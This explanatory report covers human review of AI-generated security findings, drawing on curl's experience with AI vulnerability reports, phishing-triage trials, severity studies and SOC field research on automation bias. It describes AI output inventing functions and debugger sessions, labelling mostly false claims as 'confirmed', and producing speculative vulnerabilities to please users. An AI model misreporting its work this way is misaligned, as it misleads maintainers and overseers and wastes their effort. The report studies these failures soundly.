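# Human review of AI-generated security findings: how many errors it catches, and the problem of automation bias

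## What is an AI-generated security finding, and what does its reviewer decide?

In human review of AI-generated security findings, a person checks what an AI system has concluded about an attack or a software flaw. A finding is a claim about security made by a tool or model, such as "this email is malicious" or "this function has a buffer overflow" (a flaw that lets data run past the end of the memory set aside for it). Security tools have produced findings for decades, mostly by matching fixed rules. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now produce them too, with fluent written explanations and faster than people can check them.

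Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's systems, investigate alerts and respond to attacks, do much of the checking. *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) describes teams of analysts, ranked from Tier 1 to Tier 3, who deal with alerts from many sources. They start with triage, which means deciding whether a finding is real, how serious it is and who should act. Software projects also triage reports of flaws in their code.

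### Kinds of finding

An alert verdict states whether a suspicious event is an attack. When an employee reports a suspicious email, Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent analyses the text, opens links and files in a safe environment, and classifies the report as a real threat or a false alarm, giving its reasons in plain language. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) mentions an email that impersonated Microsoft 365, for which the correct verdict is "malicious". A preview version of the agent also handles other alerts, including those for "password spray", in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts.

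A vulnerability report claims that a program has a flaw an attacker could use. In May 2026, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, received such a report from a scan of curl's source code with Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" in about 178,000 lines of code (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*).

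An explanation of a binary program describes what software does when the analyst has its machine code but not its source code. Malware usually arrives in this form. An analyst might give a model one function from a suspicious file and get back the explanation that it collects saved browser passwords and sends them to a remote server.

An incident summary condenses logs and alerts into an account of what happened, such as "the attacker logged in with a stolen password on Monday, reached two servers and copied no data". A threat-intelligence summary condenses outside reports about attackers and their methods, and Microsoft offers a Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent to do this. A summary contains many findings. If only "copied no data" is false, the company may still fail to warn its customers.

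Any of these can contain a hallucination, an invented fact in the model's output. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples nonexistent programming interfaces and made-up entries in the CVE database, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

### What the reviewer has to decide

Ding and colleagues describe triage of vulnerability reports as checking whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, assessing its impact, and filtering out duplicates and spurious claims. Reviewers make much the same decisions about the other kinds of finding.

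| Finding | Is it true? | Is it a security matter? | How severe is it? | Is it new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert or phishing verdict | Did the event happen as described? | Is it an attack, or an administrator at work? | Did anyone click, and what can that account reach? | Does it belong to an incident already open? |
| Vulnerability report | Does the code behave as described? | Does the flaw give an attacker something they should not have? | How hard is it to exploit, and on how many systems? | Has anyone reported or fixed it before? |
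| Explanation of a binary | Does the program contain this behaviour? | Is the behaviour hostile, or normal for such software? | What could it do on this network? | Is it a variant of known malware? |
| Incident or threat summary | Does each statement match the logs or source reports? | Do the events amount to an intrusion? | What did the attacker reach? | Does it add anything to what the team knows? |

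The most direct way to check a vulnerability report is with a proof of concept, meaning code or steps that trigger the flaw. A summary has no equivalent, so its reviewer has to check it against the logs.

A claim can pass this test and still be wrong as a security finding. For example, according to the methodology note in the Mythos report on curl, every candidate finding had been inspected a second time against the source code. Stenberg and his security team then spent several hours on the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and accepted one as a vulnerability. They counted three as false positives because curl's documentation already describes those shortcomings, and they judged another to be "just a bug". Reading the code again would probably not have removed these four, because the disagreement was about what curl promises its users.

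curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* puts many real defects outside the category of security problems. Small memory leaks are on the list, as are transfers that never end, and so, in most cases, are flaws that let a malicious server crash curl and do nothing worse. The reasoning is that such a server can already cause similar trouble by stalling, and that applications have to cope with ordinary crashes anyway. A model could therefore report a crash correctly, supply a working proof of concept, and still get a rejection.

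The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, make a similar distinction. Their threat model calls a bug a "weakness", not a breach in itself, if an attacker can use it only after breaking some other protection. A documentation patch on the Linux Kernel Mailing List adds that most bugs sent to the kernel's security team are regular bugs that reporters wrongly classed as security bugs. That statement is about all reports, not only those made with AI.

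A model can also find a real flaw but misjudge its severity. The curl team uses four levels, from Low (very hard to exploit or unlikely to be exploited) to Critical (a remote attacker without an account can easily take over a system in a common configuration). The one Mythos finding that survived review was rated Low. The team discusses Low and Medium issues in public, and keeps High and Critical ones private until a release with a fix is ready. If a model finds a real flaw that depends on a rarely used option and rates it High, that rating would tie up the security team in an unnecessary private process. Rating a dangerous flaw too low is worse, because the team would discuss it in public before users have a fix. Competent people also disagree about severity. The curl team refuses to use CVSS, a common numerical scoring system, because it considers the scores unreliable, while other organisations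 assign CVSS scores to the same curl flaws.

Novelty has become harder to judge because many people run similar models on the same code. The Linux kernel project now asks reporters, in its documentation, to treat any bug they found with AI help as public, since several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who heads the project, said the resulting duplicate reports had made its security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable, according to Tom's Hardware. Ding and colleagues point out that developers also fix many vulnerabilities silently, without a CVE entry, so a model can present such a flaw as a discovery and a search of the public record will not show that it is old.

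### Counting errors in 100 cases

Suppose employees report 100 suspicious emails, 12 of which are phishing. This proportion is realistic. Bono found that 11 of 93 randomly selected emails reported by Microsoft employees were malicious. The AI verdicts in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Really malicious | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI verdict "malicious" | 10 | 5 | 15 |
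| AI verdict "harmless" | 2 | 83 | 85 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious or vulnerable, here 12%. A false positive is a finding that reports a threat or flaw that does not exist, such as the "malicious" verdicts on five harmless emails. A false negative is a real threat or flaw that the AI judged harmless or did not report, such as the two phishing emails with a "harmless" verdict. Precision is the share of reported threats that are real, here 10 out of 15, or 67%. Recall is the share of real threats that the AI reports, here 10 out of 12, or 83%.

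The AI classifies 93 emails in 100 correctly, but a tool that called every email harmless would classify 88 correctly and stop no attacks. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 12 emails in 1,000 were phishing, and the AI flagged the same proportions of malicious and harmless emails as before, it would flag 10 phishing emails and about 56 harmless ones. Its precision would drop from 67% to about 15% without any change in the AI.

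Scoring the AI and the reviewer requires a ground truth, the correct answer for each case. Experts usually supply it. In Bono's trial, which Microsoft conducted on its own product, expert graders and security researchers determined the status of each email. For a flaw reported in curl, the project's security team decides. If the experts are wrong about a case, a reviewer who gets it right is scored as wrong.

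The AI in the table makes seven errors. The reviewer's catch rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, so correcting four of the seven gives 57%. Accepting wrong AI output is over-reliance, which human factors research calls misuse. Rejecting correct output is under-reliance, or disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a frequent cause of it. Both need to be counted, because a reviewer who reversed every verdict would have a perfect catch rate but would also make 93 correct answers wrong. Wrongly dismissing even one phishing alert would lower recall from 83% to 75%.

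### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of searching for evidence oneself. Published definitions differ slightly in emphasis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that people discount information that contradicts the machine. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024), a review of 48 articles, stresses that analysts fail to look for such information. The difference matters in practice because putting the sender's details on the screen might help an analyst who never looked them up, but would do little for one who saw them and discounted them.

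Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. For example, an agent labels a message from the company's payroll provider as phishing, and the analyst blocks the provider's address without checking where the message came from. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, an analyst reviewing overnight logins might see one from a country where the company has no staff and ignore it because the tool raised no alert. The categories overlap when an AI calls a phishing email harmless and the analyst agrees, because the analyst has both followed wrong advice and missed an attack.

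Reviewers can accept an AI's error for reasons other than automation bias. An analyst may examine a phishing email carefully and still be fooled by it, as the AI was, and would have been fooled without the AI. Accepting the error is called over-reliance, and automation bias is one possible cause of it. To distinguish automation bias from the difficulty of the case, an experiment needs a comparison group that judges the same cases without AI advice.

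### Where the person stands

Organisations can place a reviewer at different points in the process, and the placement limits which errors the reviewer is able to catch.

A person who reviews every case could catch all seven errors in the table. But they would still have to look at all 100 emails, so the AI saves time only if its verdicts make each review shorter or put the urgent cases first.

If a person reviews only the cases that the AI flags, the workload falls to 15 emails. A perfect reviewer would then remove all five false positives and raise precision to 100%. The two missed phishing emails would never reach the reviewer, so they would not count as the reviewer's omission errors. Recall would stay at 83%, and the catch rate could not exceed five out of seven, or 71%. Microsoft's agent works this way. It closes the reports it classifies as false alarms and leaves those it classifies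 as malicious open for an analyst. It labels the closed reports "False Positive", which refers to the employee's suspicion and not to an error by the agent. Bono calls this arrangement "resolve-benign" and favours it, partly because it saves so much time, but notes that its benefit depends on the agent's recall.

A vulnerability scan tends to limit review to the code it flags, even if nobody intends it, because the reviewer receives a list of suspected flaws and has little reason to reread the rest. The Mythos report on curl listed five findings and also stated that it had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, which is far harder to check than any of the five. While Stenberg was writing about the report, outside researchers sent the project more suspected problems.

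A team that reviews only flagged cases cannot learn from its own reviews how many attacks the AI misses. It can estimate that number by also reviewing a random sample of the cases the AI did not flag. If an analyst reads a random fifth of the 85 emails that the AI called harmless, each missed phishing email has a one-in-five chance of being in the sample, so sampling is a poor way to stop a particular attack.

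In review by appeal, a person looks at a case only when somebody objects to the verdict. This takes the least work, but it is more likely to catch errors that annoy people. A supplier whose invoices keep landing in quarantine will complain, but nobody reports a phishing email that the AI let through until someone recognises it as phishing, possibly after an employee has entered a password on a fake page.

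## How often are the findings wrong before a person checks them?

Published error rates for AI security findings range from under 10% to about 95%, and even a single batch can have two very different rates, depending on what counts as an error. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security flaws, sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities, so 89% of the claims were wrong. But the team agreed that 41 of the 45 described a real problem in the code, and by that measure only 9% were wrong. Both rates follow from the verdicts Stenberg published in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*.

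An error rate therefore depends as much on which findings someone chose to include as on what counts as correct.

### Choosing the denominator

A model's suspicions often pass through several stages before a maintainer sees them. Suppose a model lists 1,000 suspicious places in a program, and 60 of them are real vulnerabilities. A second program tries to trigger each one and keeps the 100 that produce a visible fault. An engineer then reads those 100 and sends 60 reports to the maintainers. With invented numbers for the real flaws at each stage, the results might look like this:

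| Stage | Findings | Real vulnerabilities | Precision | Real vulnerabilities lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model candidates | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 0 |
| After automated filtering | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 60 | 48 | 80% | 12 |

The model's developer could truthfully publish any of the three precision figures. The last one describes the reports that reach the maintainers, and it depends as much on the filter and the engineer as on the model. Each stage also discards some real flaws, which precision does not measure.

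Real programmes filter findings heavily. A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw findings to 99 reports, according to GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes.* (November 2026). Without a filter, reviewers have to triage every finding. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quoted an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, security engineers would need 1,780 hours to triage them, and Contrast put the labour cost at $128,000. Contrast sells security products, so it has an interest in making raw AI scans look expensive, but the arithmetic holds for any tool that produces that many findings.

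In October 2025, the curl team finished checking 809 potential issues from two AI scanning tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. The team confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or some 120, as Stenberg reported in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. These fixes include ordinary bugs, so the 15% is not directly comparable to the share of vulnerability reports that curl confirms in a good year, although the two figures are similar.

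### Reports sent to curl, 2019 to 2026

From 2019, curl paid people who reported real vulnerabilities, an arrangement called a bug bounty. In *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, Stenberg (posting as bagder) counted 78 confirmed vulnerabilities (15%) among the 520 reports received by spring 2025. Another 104 reports (20%) described bugs that were not vulnerabilities, 11 (2%) were "AI slop", a common name for worthless AI-generated material, and the remaining 327 failed for other reasons. Even when AI slop was rare, 85% of reports did not describe a vulnerability, which is the baseline for judging the later figures.

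The share of real vulnerabilities then fell to about a third of its earlier level. Stenberg (2025) reported in *Death by a thousand slops* that, as of early July 2025, about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities and about 20% were AI slop. Slop alone cannot explain a drop that large. Stenberg wrote that poor reports with no obvious sign of AI were also increasing, and that he often suspected AI had written those too.

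He published a list of 21 slop reports, six of which had "buffer overflow" in the title. In his October 2026 talk, he analyzed one slop report. The function it described as faulty does not exist. The reporter had included what looked like output from gdb, a debugger used to pause and inspect a running program, but nobody had run that debugging session. The crash was made up, as were the values shown for the processor's registers, which are its small internal storage slots. Debugger output normally counts as good evidence because a person who has it has usually run the program, but a language model can produce the same text without running anything.

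Three or four of the seven people on curl's security team worked on each report, for between half an hour and three hours each. Only one in 20 reports described a real vulnerability, so by these estimates the team spent at least 30 hours of work per vulnerability. Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but according to the Linux news site LWN, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. On 1 February 2026 the project ended the bounty and left HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports.

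curl returned to HackerOne in March, without rewards. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April the confirmed share was back at 15% to 16%, slop was no longer a problem, and a much larger share of the remaining reports described real bugs. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. He inferred that almost all of them involved AI, based on their wording, their length, and duplicates too detailed for people to have written independently.

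curl stopped paying for reports at nearly the same time as AI models improved, so its figures cannot separate the two effects. Stenberg gives most of the credit to better tools. He told Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, that HackerOne had done almost nothing new and that many projects outside HackerOne had seen the same improvement. In a Mastodon poll that he called unscientific, people from more than two dozen other projects agreed with him. But GitHub still ran a bounty programme, and in May 2026 one of its security engineers complained of a large number of reports that had no proof of concept or described attacks that did not hold up on inspection, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Better models may have made good reports easier to write everywhere, while the end of payments at curl removed a reason to send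 bad ones.

By autumn 2026 curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. Stenberg wrote in *Tag Archives* that slop reports were "practically gone". Earlier in the year, about 43% of vulnerability reports had described ordinary bugs. If that figure and the April confirmation rate apply to the same months, roughly four reports in ten described neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Some of these are probably duplicates, and others concern behaviour that curl documents. Stenberg writes in *Category Archives* that documented behaviour is a common theme among the reports he rejects.

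The improvement has not reduced the work. In late May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). Someone who knows the code can quickly dismiss a report about a function that does not exist. A detailed report about a real function takes longer, and in his October talk Stenberg put the effort at hours to days per issue. The maintainers took no vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. Even so, by November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, the same number the bounty produced between 2019 and July 2025.

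### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

The most common mistake in curl's recent AI findings is calling a bug a vulnerability. The table shows the team's conclusions on four sets of findings, all reported by Stenberg. The Mythos row covers only the five claimed vulnerabilities discussed earlier.

| Source and date | Findings | Curl's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPath and Aisle, October 2025 | 809 potential issues | About 15% confirmed as problems |
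| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false positives |
| Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 issues | 1 treated as a vulnerability by 12 June |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 3 not bugs, 1 completely wrong |

An engineer at the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI. Stenberg presumed that the engineer had used OpenAI's models, as he wrote in Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. A specialist had therefore handled that list before it reached curl.

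The Mythos report also described about 20 bugs that it did not claim were vulnerabilities, and barely any were false positives. Stenberg presumed that the scan had used a high threshold for certainty. The report was nearly always right about whether the code misbehaved, but its vulnerability claims were right only one time in five. The OSS Scanner results show the same pattern on a larger scale. The scanner supplied proofs of concept with its findings, but the team still had to decide whether the behaviour put any user at risk.

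The one completely wrong finding had the issue backwards. A maintainer who trusted its explanation and merged the recommended patch would have replaced correct code in curl with the vulnerability the finding described.

Stenberg attributes many of the mislabelled bugs to the way models search. They try unusual sequences of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, although no real application may ever use that sequence. Users tend to report problems they have run into. Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer at the internet company Cloudflare, told CyberScoop that AI tools raise many more false alarms when they scan programs in C and C++, which can contain kinds of memory error that languages such as Rust prevent. Curl is written in C, so a scan of a program in a safer language might have a different error rate. Bourzikas also said that the tools tend to give users what they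 ask for, so a request for vulnerabilities produces speculative ones.

The results in the table do not rank the tools, because later tools searched code from which earlier ones had removed the easier bugs. AI scans had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the eight to ten months before the Mythos report. With fewer flaws left to find, precision would tend to fall even if the tools were equally good. By November, the curl team had also raised its threshold for calling something a Low-severity vulnerability, so some findings it labelled "just a bug" might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. That makes the drop from 15% or 16% to 11% hard to interpret.

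A low confirmation rate can also hide an important discovery. In September 2026 Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, used OSS Scanner to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years. During an upload, a malicious server could make curl use memory it had already released and, in rare conditions, run the attacker's code. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it High and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A team that had stopped reading the scanner's mostly trivial output would have missed that report.

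### Errors in severity

OSS Scanner rated one of its 45 findings Medium and the other 44 Low. The curl team lowered the Medium finding to Low, agreed with four of the Low ratings, and decided that the other 40 had no security severity. Human reporters also overstate severity. Stenberg considers it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem, and says the team could quickly rate over 90% of submissions in recent years below High.

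A controlled test found the same tendency in models without any reporter who might gain from exaggeration. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, took 384 known vulnerabilities and asked four models how urgently an organisation should respond to each. The researchers, from Macquarie University and the Australian research agency CSIRO, used a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. It has four questions:

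- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- Can they automate the attack?
- How much technical damage could it do?
- How badly would it harm the organisation's work or people's wellbeing?

A decision tree turns the answers into one of four recommendations, from monitoring the flaw to fixing it immediately. The team tried 12 wordings of the prompt and three imaginary organisations: a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre. They ran everything three times, for a total of over 165,000 queries.

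All four models overrated urgency more often than they underrated it. Gemini Flash 1.5 did best, with about 22,200 correct recommendations and 11,900 that were too urgent. It was the only model that was right more often than it overrated urgency. DeepSeek R1 overrated urgency about 26,600 times. Prompts with worked examples generally gave better answers.

These models are old, and three of the four were small, cheap versions even when new, so the size of the error probably does not apply to current systems. The reference answers are also partly artificial, because the US cybersecurity agency CISA had answered only the first three questions for each vulnerability. The researchers had to supply the fourth answer themselves, since it depends on the organisation. The direction of the error is better supported, because the curl team observed an error in the same direction in a different kind of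 model more than a year later.

Reviewers can handle a consistent upward bias more easily than random error. If a model rarely underrates flaws, they can concentrate on the high ratings and look for reasons to lower them. But overrating also makes the ratings less useful for deciding what to read first. In the Contrast Security example, the scan rated 1,000 of its 3,560 findings as high severity. Checking those alone would take 500 hours at half an hour each.

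### Errors in alert verdicts

The same model reviewing security alerts can miss every attack or catch nearly all of them, depending on what evidence it can consult. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They tested GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B in two arrangements. The attacker in the test data scanned a web server for weaknesses, tried many passwords, and then attempted to get in.

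In the first arrangement, each model had to give a verdict based on a description of an alert and a summary of the network logs. None of the models identified any of the malicious cases. Gemma classified every case as harmless, regardless of the information it received.

The second arrangement divided the work into steps. One model planned the investigation by choosing from a short list of prepared database queries, which it ran on logs from Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic for attacks. It could add one query of its own and a text search. A second model summarised the results. A third then gave a verdict or triggered another round of evidence gathering. The same four models now identified 93% of malicious cases on average, and GPT-5-mini identified all of them across 100 runs.

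Help Net Security attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model. That may overstate the structure's role, because the models in the second arrangement could also look up details in the logs, while those in the first had only a high-level summary. An analyst with only the summary might have missed the attack too. The experiment does show that an error rate depends on the whole system, including its data and tools, and that testing the model alone can give a badly misleading estimate of the error rate of a product built on it.

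The 93% is also a measure of recall, and the results on harmless cases were much weaker. GPT-5-mini classified every harmless case as "uncertain", and the other models were cautious to varying degrees. The researchers defend this caution by arguing that missing a real threat is worse. But in the earlier example of 100 reported emails, 88 of them harmless, an agent that flagged all 12 phishing emails and called the rest uncertain would make no outright mistakes, and a person would still have to read all 100.

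The study used one attack scenario from one dataset, with an artificial alert instead of one from a real detection system. Repeating the test 100 times shows how consistently a model handles that attack but gives little evidence of how it would handle others. The researchers say that testing on more varied data and real alerts is a necessary next step.

### What the error rates leave out

The Norwegian researchers could measure missed attacks because they knew which cases were malicious. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in curl, so its maintainers can count the false positives in a report but can only guess at the false negatives. Later discoveries reveal some of them. Mythos found one confirmed vulnerability in May 2026, and by 12 June curl had 18 waiting to be announced with the next release. Unless most of the others were fixed before the scan or introduced after it, Mythos missed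 more vulnerabilities than it found. Mythos also reported no memory-safety flaws, so it missed the High-severity one that Tong reported in September if the faulty code was already there in May.

Stenberg's talk lists 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox in spring 2026, along with 127 security flaws in Chrome, up from 30. These totals show that developers accepted many findings as real, but they can't be used to calculate precision without a count of the rejected candidates, or recall without an estimate of the vulnerabilities still in the code.

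It also matters who confirmed a finding. Curl received its Mythos scan through an offer under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to the model. Stenberg never got direct access, and someone who had it ran the scan for him. The report labelled its five findings "confirmed" before anyone at curl had seen them, and the later email from OSS Scanner announced 45 "security vulnerabilities". Those labels add up to 50 vulnerabilities, but curl's own team counted six.

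Maintainers have an interest in rejecting reports, because each vulnerability they accept means an advisory, a CVE entry and work for everyone who has to install the update. Stenberg has said he aims to reject more reports of flaws that would not affect real users. However, curl cannot dismiss every minor flaw, because the CVE programme has an appeals process. If the project refuses an entry for a real vulnerability, someone else can assign one.

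## How do analysts check AI output in daily work?

Banstola, Irving and colleagues reported in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) that analysts at one university SOC reused all or part of an AI assistant's written report on 98 of 108 tickets (91%), but kept its verdict on only 72 (67%). A ticket is the record of one alert and how the team handled it. The analysts did more than approve the assistant's output, but nobody investigated the tickets a second time, so it is unknown whether their changes were right.

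The other field studies also don't measure what share of an AI's errors analysts catch. They record what analysts ask the AI, what they change and what they say about it. Measuring the share of errors caught requires experiments in which the correct answers are known.

### What analysts ask a chatbot

eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks for attacks, let its analysts use GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, and logged what they typed. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts wrote between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts decided when to use the model. It could read what they pasted in, but it had no access to the internet or to the SOC's own systems.

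About 31% of the queries were about commands, typically what a line of instructions would do. Another 22% were requests for help writing or editing text, and 11% were about code, scripts or search patterns. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts wanted evidence and made the decisions themselves.

The 4% figure is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. GPT-4's explanations of commands often described the likely intent and pointed out suspicious behaviour, so an analyst who asked only what a command did could still receive something close to a verdict. The model also had no access to the rest of the alert, so analysts had little reason to ask it for a decision. People mostly ask what a command does when they don't know, so they would have trouble noticing a wrong explanation.

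Analysts may have used some queries to check earlier answers. The researchers identified 532 conversations with more than one query, and the most common two-step pattern was a pair of questions about commands. The analyst might have been testing a doubtful answer or just moving on to the next command. The log did not record anything the analyst did outside the chat window, such as looking up the command in a manual. Analysts noticed some mistakes. One stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while two others saw apparent errors and kept using it for months.

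The researchers did not measure the accuracy of GPT-4's answers or of the investigations. Use was very uneven, and one analyst wrote about 600 of the queries. eSentire and CSIRO funded the study.

### What analysts change in an AI report

The university SOC's assistant did much more of the work than eSentire's chatbot. Two doctoral students joined the SOC as entry-level analysts, worked regular shifts during about 14 months of fieldwork, and built the assistant, which they called the Companion. Given a ticket, it looks up outside addresses in reputation services, searches the SOC's logs for the computer involved, and identifies its owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It has read-only access to data and systems.

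The other analysts could use the Companion for the last four months. The 108 tickets date from late April to the end of July 2026. Six analysts worked on them, and three of the six handled 100. The researchers gave access only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced, to reduce the risk that wrong information would go unnoticed. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, so the sample may contain fewer unusual cases than the full queue.

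The counts in the paper allow a full comparison of the Companion's verdicts with the analysts' final ones:

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them towards "benign". They accepted all 38 benign verdicts, which may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless. But if the Companion had confidently dismissed a real attack, that ticket would be among those 38. The deployment therefore gives some evidence that analysts remove false alarms, but none that they catch missed attacks.

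Many of the changes came from local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 involved the same kind of alert, about a Cloudflare service that makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. The traffic looks odd, but university students often use such services. The analysts knew this, but none of the Companion's tools could have provided that information.

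Banstola and colleagues found one clear error by the Companion among the seven cases that it labelled "malicious" and the analyst labelled "benign". The alert linked to a page about a malware sample as background reading, and the Companion reported the sample as if it were on the computer under investigation. The researchers considered the other six cases judgement calls. They built the Companion, with funding from the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, so they were not neutral judges of its mistakes.

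Analysts rarely questioned the Companion directly, and on 91 of the 108 tickets they sent it no message after the opening request. They could still check its work, because the interface displayed every search and its raw result. On 51 tickets they added their own screenshots, which suggests that they had looked something up. On 26 tickets they deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain, so anyone who read only the final report would not know about the uncertainty.

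The three main users' median times from loading a ticket into the Companion to closing it ranged from about 8 to 21 minutes. These times include interruptions and the Companion's running time, so checking itself took less time. Near the end of the study, one of the three said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

### Why screenshots changed the analysts' minds

At first the Companion gave its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then added software that opened the web page behind each lookup and put a screenshot of it in the report. The model could not produce images, so a screenshot was good evidence that the lookup had happened.

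The share of the SOC's tickets that went through the Companion rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Screenshots were probably one reason, but the researchers also improved the report layout during that time, and analysts learned to write their own instructions for the Companion. After the change, analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of 105 tickets.

A screenshot can confirm that a reputation service returned a certain result, but not that the result is relevant to the alert. The Companion had looked up the malware sample from the background link, and a real screenshot of that page would have made its mistake look well supported. Including a screenshot is also weak evidence that the analyst studied it, since the SOC's reports normally included screenshots.

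### What practitioners say about their own checking

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers (*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, 2026). German public research bodies and the company nicos AG supported the work.

The interviewers presented five risks of language models: hallucination, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. Participants in almost all interviews rated over-reliance highest, mainly because it could let an attack through. The researchers acknowledge that the list may have made these risks seem more important, although participants had also raised concerns before they saw it.

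Most interviewees stressed that a person should verify AI output before it takes effect, and described this as established practice. A few admitted they did not always do it. The true number may be higher because, as Thurner and colleagues point out, people tend to overstate how carefully they check.

One SOC manager explained how reviews could disappear without anyone deciding to drop them. People find that a chatbot works in daily life, so they begin to trust it at work too. They skip one review because that is easier, then another, and eventually the model makes many of the decisions. The researchers classed this as the manager's expectation, not something that had already happened.

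Thurner and colleagues grouped the interviewees' explanations for over-reliance into seven human factors:

- **Lack of expertise:** analysts who know less about a subject trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do.
- **Familiarisation:** constant use weakens the ability to check independently.
- **Normalisation:** as trust grows, people slide into accepting output uncritically.
- **Time pressure:** a heavy workload makes the AI's answer a tempting shortcut.
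- **Burnout and fatigue:** exhausted people have less energy for critical thinking.
- **Presentation bias:** a wrong explanation can still be coherent and persuasive.
- **Identification:** people feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI.

These are practitioners' own theories, and interviews cannot show which of them cause people to accept errors. The first creates a problem for SOCs, because some interviewees argued that only experts can reliably spot mistakes in AI output, yet many people think the tools help junior staff most.

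### Safeguards named and safeguards used

The interviewees recommended many protections that their own organisations did not have. Almost all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, but only one reported using it. Others suggested fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialised data, but none had done so because they lacked the data, money or expertise.

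Participants also recommended running models on the organisation's own machines to protect data, but 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their SOC. One security chief said employees bypassed the company's safeguards by forwarding data to private email accounts so they could put it into ChatGPT.

Retrieval and fine-tuning are meant to prevent errors before a person sees the output. Where they are missing, more errors reach the reviewer. Many interviewees wanted models to give reasons and sources to make review easier, but others doubted this would help. One analyst warned that citations are not always reliable, and an engineer observed that a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

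### The cost of checking and the limits on autonomy

Checking can use up the time that AI saves. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025, nearly all from the forum r/cybersecurity. Ten posts described the burden of verifying and correcting AI output. One poster's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the AI as dealing with incidents. Another poster had used a model to write search patterns for firewall rules and was unsure whether it had saved any time once they had checked the patterns.

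Ten posts is a small number, and 54 of the 64 opinions about efficiency were favourable. One self-described senior analyst claimed that an AI tool had cut the average time to triage an alert from around 45 minutes to less than two. They also said that the AI could not act on its own and that analysts reviewed its work. If the two minutes include that review, analysts have very little time to check an investigation that used to take around 45 minutes.

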